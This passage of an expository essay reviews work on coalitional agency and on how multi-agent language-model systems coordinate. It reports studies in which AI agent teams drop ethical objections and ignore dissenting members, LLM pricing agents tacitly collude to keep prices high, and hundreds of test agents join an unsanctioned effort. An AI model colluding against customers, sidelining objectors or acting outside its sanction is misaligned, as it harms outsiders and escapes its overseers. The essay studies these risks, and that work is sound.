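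But the result may be inefficient. If A wants only the icing and B only the sponge, and A cuts the cake down the middle, each gets half of what it wants when both could have had all of it. The rule isn't fully incentive-compatible either. If A knows that B cares only about the cherry, A can put the cherry on a thin slice and keep the rest.

Ngo suggests other simple procedures, such as giving each agent control over one kind of decision or picking an agent at random to decide. He then sketches a more ambitious design, which he calls coalitional agency. It uses a different method for each part of a decision:

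- A prediction market, where the members bet on what will happen, supplies the group's beliefs.
- An auction chooses its plans. Members bid for the right to carry out a plan and receive the reward that it produces.
- A vote settles its values. Ngo favours a random ballot, which picks each option with a probability equal to its share of the vote.

A prediction market can reproduce Critch's shifting weights. Suppose A thinks the chance of rain is 90% and B thinks it is 10%. They start with equal wealth, and each divides its money between shares that pay out if it rains and shares that pay out if it doesn't, in proportion to its beliefs. The price of a bet on rain settles at 0.5. If it rains, A ends up with nine times as much money as B, which matches the ratio of their weights in Critch's result. Ngo takes that result as evidence that bargaining over procedures tends to lead to something like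 a prediction market.

The random ballot avoids Arrow's theorem because it doesn't produce a fixed ranking, and it also encourages compromise. If A and B vote for different options, each has a 50% chance of getting its way. Suppose each agent values its own favourite at 1, the other's favourite at 0 and a compromise at 0.7. If both vote for the compromise, each gets 0.7 instead of an expected 0.5. Ngo acknowledges that the ballot rewards agents for starting from extreme positions to win concessions. The auction has a similar weakness. Ngo expects that rational agents will never bid more than a plan is worth to them, but a commenter pointed out that an agent might overbid to mislead the others and profit later.

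Ngo hypothesises that expected-utility maximisers who bargain over procedures would in many cases arrive at something like this design. No one has proved this, and he calls the work vague and tentative. He also leaves open whether the procedures that agents can trust would produce outcomes close to those of ideal bargaining.

Another commenter doubted that we can learn much about coalitions from incentive compatibility. By the revelation principle, a standard result, any procedure has an equivalent in which the agents report their information and the procedure plays their best strategies for them. Honest reporting is an equilibrium of the new procedure and leads to the same outcomes as the original. If we can redesign procedures like this, requiring honesty doesn't narrow down what a coalition might do.

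### Fairness and the independence axiom

Scott Garrabrant, whose work Ngo draws on, rejects the independence axiom. He argues that rational agents should be able to lock in values such as fairness through prior agreements, or even hypothetical ones.

Suppose A and B have equal claims to a cake that they can't divide. If their group is indifferent between giving it to A and giving it to B, but prefers a coin toss to either because it is fair, the group violates the independence axiom, so it can't be an expected-utility maximiser.

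Such a group could maximise the product of its members' expected utilities, as in the Nash bargaining solution. Giving the cake to either agent outright scores 1 × 0 = 0, while the toss scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Multiplying also avoids the problem of units, because doubling A's utilities doubles every score and leaves the ranking unchanged. But the group still has to set a zero point for each member, usually what that member would get without an agreement.

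The toss creates a new problem once the coin has landed. Suppose A wins. Giving A the cake now scores 0, while tossing again scores 0.25. A group that recalculated after each toss would keep tossing and never hand over the cake, and a stranger could charge it a fee for each new toss. Defenders of the independence axiom can use this to argue that rational agents should obey the axiom. Garrabrant's view suggests that the group should treat the first toss as settling the matter because its members agreed to that beforehand. A fair group of this kind therefore needs a binding agreement, or something equivalent, to behave sensibly over time.

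One critic expected that such a group wouldn't last, because its members could pick a leader at random and become an ordinary maximiser. Ngo replied that this is far from efficient. Whether he is right depends on the members' utilities. If each of two members has a utility equal to their share of a cake, a random leader who takes everything gives each an expected utility of 0.5, the same as an equal split. If utility is the square root of the share, a random leader still gives each an expected 0.5, but an equal split gives each about 0.71.

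### Are groups and their members the same kind of thing?

In *Hierarchical Agency*, a conversation with the language model Claude, Jan Kulveit asks for a mathematical theory of agents made up of other agents, such as a company with departments. He wants it to describe groups and their members as the same kind of object. A theory in which agents vote and the result is a contract doesn't qualify, because a contract isn't an agent. The theory should also represent goals and beliefs, and describe conflicts between levels, such as a group gaining power at its members' expense.

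Harsanyi's theorem meets the first demand surprisingly well, because the members and the group are all expected-utility maximisers, and several groups can merge into a larger one by the same rule. Critch's framework can also combine agents one after another. But neither theory can describe a conflict between a group and its members, because the merged agent has no interests apart from theirs.

Kulveit offers no such theory yet, and some of Ngo's readers doubt that one set of principles could apply at every level. The cells of a body live or die together, so evolution strongly favours full cooperation among them. People in a community have partly separate fates, so evolution favours both cooperation and competition.

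Another critic argued that some useful agents have no members, such as a simple chess program with a fixed way of scoring positions. The Portuguese man o' war is a colony of specialised organisms, but they work together so closely that we can usually predict its behaviour by treating it as one animal. Ngo replied that an agent with unlimited foresight might look like a single maximiser, but that a coalition is a better model of agents that can't plan for everything. He hasn't yet made this claim about which model is more useful precise enough to test.

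A reader of Kulveit's post suggested that several agents together have a goal if some combination of beliefs and utilities would make their joint action better than every alternative. Suppose two agents can each choose heads, choose tails or toss a coin. If both choose heads, they pass this test, because a group that valued two heads most would do the same. If both toss, they fail, because the expected utility of the two tosses is an average over results they could have chosen outright, so it can't exceed that of the best result. Each agent might still have its own goal and be tossing because it expects the other to exploit any predictable choice.

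The reader called this model extremely simplistic. The model also assumes that agents at every level maximise expected utility, so a group that tosses a coin to be fair would fail the test too.

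## When many AI agents act as a unit, whom does it serve?

An observer can check whether a set of agents behaves as a unit without knowing what goal the set has, or whether it has one. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, does this with information theory, treating a group as more than a collection of separate agents if its joint state helps predict its future in a way that the members' separate states do not.

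Suppose two lamps are each on half the time. If they match now, they will match a minute later, and if they differ now, they will differ then. Seeing one lamp tells you nothing about whether the pair will match, but seeing both tells you for certain. Mutual information, written I(X; Y), is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. One of Riedl's measures is

I(V now; V next) − Σ I(Xₖ now; V next)

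where V is some feature of the whole group, Xₖ is the state of member k, and the sum runs over all members. If V is whether the lamps match, the first term is 1 bit and the others are 0, so the score is 1. This surplus is called synergy.

Now suppose the lamps are either both on or both off and never change. If V is whether they are on, each lamp alone predicts it perfectly and the score is 1 − 2 = −1. These lamps are perfectly coordinated, so a coordinated group can have a low score. Riedl therefore adds measures based on pairs and triples of agents.

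### Ten agents and a hidden number

In Riedl's experiment, ten copies of GPT-4.1 each guess a whole number from 0 to 50, and their guesses must add up to a hidden target. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They don't see one another's guesses or know how many others there are.

Agents can get stuck when they all follow the same sensible strategy. If ten agents make the same whole-number guess, the sum is always a multiple of ten, so if the target is 123, the group swings between 120 and 130. Seven guesses of 12 and three of 13 would reach the target, but the agents would have to respond differently to identical feedback.

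Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The first gave the rules and recommended halving the remaining range. The second also gave each agent a persona, such as a Serbian quantum-computing engineer who likes classical music. The third added an instruction to consider what the other agents might guess and to complement their guesses.

Success rates did not differ significantly between the three prompts. Riedl found signs of synergy with all of them, but the evidence from individual groups is weak. On the measure above, only about 3.5% of groups passed at the 5% significance level, fewer than we would expect by chance, so the finding depends on pooling the groups. On a measure based on pairs, 32% passed.

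The third prompt led agents to settle into more distinct roles, and the joint state of three agents predicted the group's next error only with this prompt. Whether the prompt also increased synergy depends on the test used. The main tests gave the weakest evidence for synergy with this prompt, but two stricter checks detected synergy only with this prompt.

Neither synergy nor redundancy (information that several agents duplicate) predicted success on its own, but groups with more of both did better. Riedl concludes that a good group needs members who contribute different things towards a shared aim. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) cites this result as evidence that coordination requires a balance between synergy and redundancy. The link to success is tentative, because groups that succeed quickly leave less data for measuring either.

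He also ran 100 groups of each of four other models with each prompt. The table shows how often they succeeded.

| Model | Rules only | With personas | Personas and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% |

Thinking about others raised the success rate by at most two percentage points over personas alone, and lowered it for three of the models. Qwen3 agents sometimes reasoned in endless loops about what the others might be doing. Riedl reduced this by telling them to repeat their last guess if they had reconsidered it more than once.

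These measures cannot be used to determine what a group is trying to do. Riedl used the group's error as V because he had set the task and knew the target. An observer who doesn't know the goal has to guess which feature to measure, and a group that reliably moves away from a target can be as predictable as one that moves towards it. A rescue team and a cartel could therefore get the same score. Riedl also warns that synergy occurs in very simple systems and does not imply sophisticated thought, so a high score would not make a group an agent in List and Pettit's sense.

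### Teams that drop their members' scruples

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams built from the same model. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models they mainly tested.

Ten of their twelve tasks were requests to a consultancy, based on cases in which US federal agencies had taken action against companies or individuals. In one, a bank wants to raise its lending profits by 25% and mentions that its most profitable customers are often poorer households and minorities who refinance or pay late fees. The other two tasks were software projects. The first was to recommend news articles that get many views, using data in which false stories get more views. The second was to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient costs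 eight times as much as discharging one.

The consultancy teams consisted of managers, specialists and interns who emailed one another, and one agent wrote the final proposal. In the software teams, a project manager divided the work among programmers, who approved one another's code. For the consultancy tasks, the single agent received a list of the team's roles and simulated a discussion among them before writing its proposal.

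Language models graded the proposals for business value and for ethics, using principles that Anthropic had published for Claude. The researchers scored the software by running it on new data. The table shows the team's average score minus the single agent's, on a scale from 0 to 1, for two versions of Claude Opus.

| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
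|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| News | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

Single agents refused more of the consultancy requests, which raised their ethics scores and lowered their business scores. But the refusals explain only part of the difference. With Opus 4.1, excluding them reduced the ethics gap from 2.92 to 2.27 points on the original seven-point scale. People who rated 74 proposals without knowing which system had written them also found the teams' proposals less ethical, giving them an average of 0.38, compared with 0.72 for the single agents' proposals, although only one person rated each proposal.

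The business gap is harder to interpret because the grading instructions penalised proposals that switched to a different or "more generic or ethical problem". An agent that replaced a harmful plan with a harmless one therefore lost business points automatically.

Shen and colleagues blame the way teams divide work. An agent asked only to complete a financial projection has less reason to think about whom the whole plan might harm. Some agents did object, but others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In effect, the willing agents formed a coalition without the objectors.

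Poor coordination can also cause the harm. In one news project, one agent wrote documentation promising to limit misinformation, while another wrote code that ranked likely misinformation higher. False stories made up 88% of the team's top 50 articles, compared with 20% for the single agent. The client had asked for less than 5%, so the team did not serve its client's stated wishes. However, the team attracted more views, 4.1 million compared with 2.7 million for the single agent.

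The results do not hold for every model. Teams of Claude Sonnet 4 showed similar gaps, but GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics both alone and in teams, and GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format. Varying size and structure across 90 consultancy teams made little difference to the gap. The results for Opus 4.5 show that a better-behaved model can help, but Opus 4.5 did not narrow the gap in the news task.

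### High prices without a conversation

Agents with different owners can also cooperate to gain at the expense of outsiders. Collusion is an example, as when a cartel raises its members' profits by charging customers more.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing products over 300 periods. Each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit, but could not send messages. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and did not mention collusion or that the competitor was a program.

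If each unit costs 1 to make, the demand formula they used implies a competitive price of about 1.47, at which each seller earns about 22 per period. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.92 and earn about 34 from each. If both sellers charge 1.92, one of them can earn about 41 by cutting its price to 1.66. But it gains the extra 7 only once, and earns about 11 less in every later period if the cut leads both sellers to return to the competitive price.

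The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two prompts, and both led to prices above the competitive level. In one prompt, they mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually increases sales. In the other, they warned against actions that "undermine profitability", and this prompt led to higher prices and nearly monopoly profits. Fish and colleagues also found high prices with GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

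The agents set high prices partly to avoid a price war. When the researchers went back to an earlier point in a run and replaced an agent's notes with advice to avoid a price war, the agent set substantially higher prices. The agents also tended to follow a competitor's price cuts and increases with their own, much as players reciprocate to sustain cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

As with the cartel in the earlier example, the high price is efficient only if we ignore the customers. Moving from the competitive price to the monopoly price reduces consumer surplus by about 39 per period, while the two sellers together gain only about 23.

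### When collusion breaks down

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether high prices survive when the sellers differ. They made some DeepSeek-R1 agents patient and others short-sighted by telling them how far ahead to maximise profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
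| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One patient agent, one older learning program | 2–8% |
| One larger model, one smaller, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences in patience and information weakened collusion, as theory predicts. A short-sighted seller has more reason to undercut, and a seller that can't see the other's price can't reliably punish undercutting. A difference in model size did not help customers, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed.

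How a firm uses a language model also affects prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a market in which the cheaper seller gets all the customers, so even a small price cut can be very profitable. In this market, most older learning programs end up near the competitive price. Language models that saw the full history of both sellers' prices and set a new price every period kept prices high. Models that saw only a summary of past results, and set probabilities for a range of prices every 25 or 50 periods, moved towards the competitive price when they faced each other.

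When the researchers mixed different setups, one agent sometimes held its price high while the other charged slightly less. The first then briefly cut its price to win customers before raising it again. Both agents could keep their prices above cost this way without settling on a fixed price.

All three studies are simulations. Airlines and online marketplaces have begun to use generative AI in pricing, but Keppo and colleagues say these uses are too recent to have produced much public data.

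### Does silent coordination count as an agreement?

US antitrust law prohibits agreements that restrain trade, but courts generally do not treat similar prices alone as proof of an agreement. The pricing agents exchanged no promises, so whether they had an agreement depends on what counts as one.

One argument for calling it an agreement is that the sellers' behaviour keeps prices high, as a contract would. Each seller keeps its price high because it expects the other to retaliate if it doesn't. Ray is willing to call an agreement binding even if only repeated play enforces it. Keppo and colleagues add that customers pay the same high price whatever the sellers were thinking, and that regulators already judge people by their conduct because regulators cannot inspect thoughts.

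The argument against is that competitors normally react to rivals' prices too. High prices can even arise between programs that don't use each other's prices. In the study by Bichler and colleagues, two copies of a learning program called UCB kept prices 93% of the way from cost to the maximum allowed, although each learned only from its own profits. It is hard to find an offer or an acceptance in that behavior.

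That example is a good reason not to infer an agreement from high prices alone. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning, while Fish and colleagues use "algorithmic collusion" for high prices that learning programs reach without human design. The two groups could accept each other's findings and still disagree about the law.

Regulators may not need to settle whether programs can agree. According to Keppo and colleagues, the US Justice Department's case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents, targeted the information sharing that makes coordination possible. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a department official, who said in 2026 that a company cannot have a serious compliance programme if nobody understands how its pricing technology works. Both approaches place responsibility on the firms, which choose what their agents see and do.

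Agents can also work together without serving their owner. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concerns a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of test agents joined one unsanctioned effort without any binding agreement.

### Can a designer get the teamwork without the collusion?

A designer usually wants agents that work well together on their assigned task but don't join forces against anyone else. Training agents to be worse at coordinating would also make them worse at the task, because both kinds of cooperation rely on the same skills. An agent that can predict how a partner will respond is more useful on a team, but it can also see why undercutting a competitor might start a price war.

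Controlling what agents know and whom they can contact is more promising. A firm's delivery robots need one another's positions, but its pricing agent doesn't need private data from a competitor's pricing agent. This has limits because competitors can see the prices that firms have to show customers. A firm could give its agent only a summary of past results, as in the setup that led to lower prices, but it has little reason to if high prices earn it more, so a regulator might have to require it.

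Instructions can also help. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to explicit instructions to avoid collusion. But Fish and colleagues found that seemingly harmless wording in a prompt changed prices considerably, so reading the prompt doesn't reliably show what an agent will do. Bichler and colleagues argue that auditors should examine how a firm deploys its agents, as well as the prompt and the model.

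When a team of agents divides up a task, the designer has to make sure that the agents still consider outsiders' interests. The designer could give every agent the same limits along with its part of the task, and let any agent that objects stop the work. Adding a reviewer is not enough, since Shen and colleagues found that reviewers often approved work without checking whether it conflicted with their own work. They suggest agents that monitor the whole team, or rules that apply to the team as a unit, but leave testing these to future work.

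Nobody has yet shown that the benefits and harms can be fully separated. With Opus 4.5, the teams' ethical disadvantage nearly disappeared in the consultancy and sepsis tasks, but so did their business advantage. In the news task, both remained. These results don't prove that the benefits and harms always go together, because Shen and colleagues chose tasks in which business goals conflict with ethics.

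A better test would give the same agents a task where coordination harms nobody, such as combining delivery routes, and then a chance to raise prices together. A successful design would save as much on the routes as an unrestricted team while keeping prices at the competitive level.
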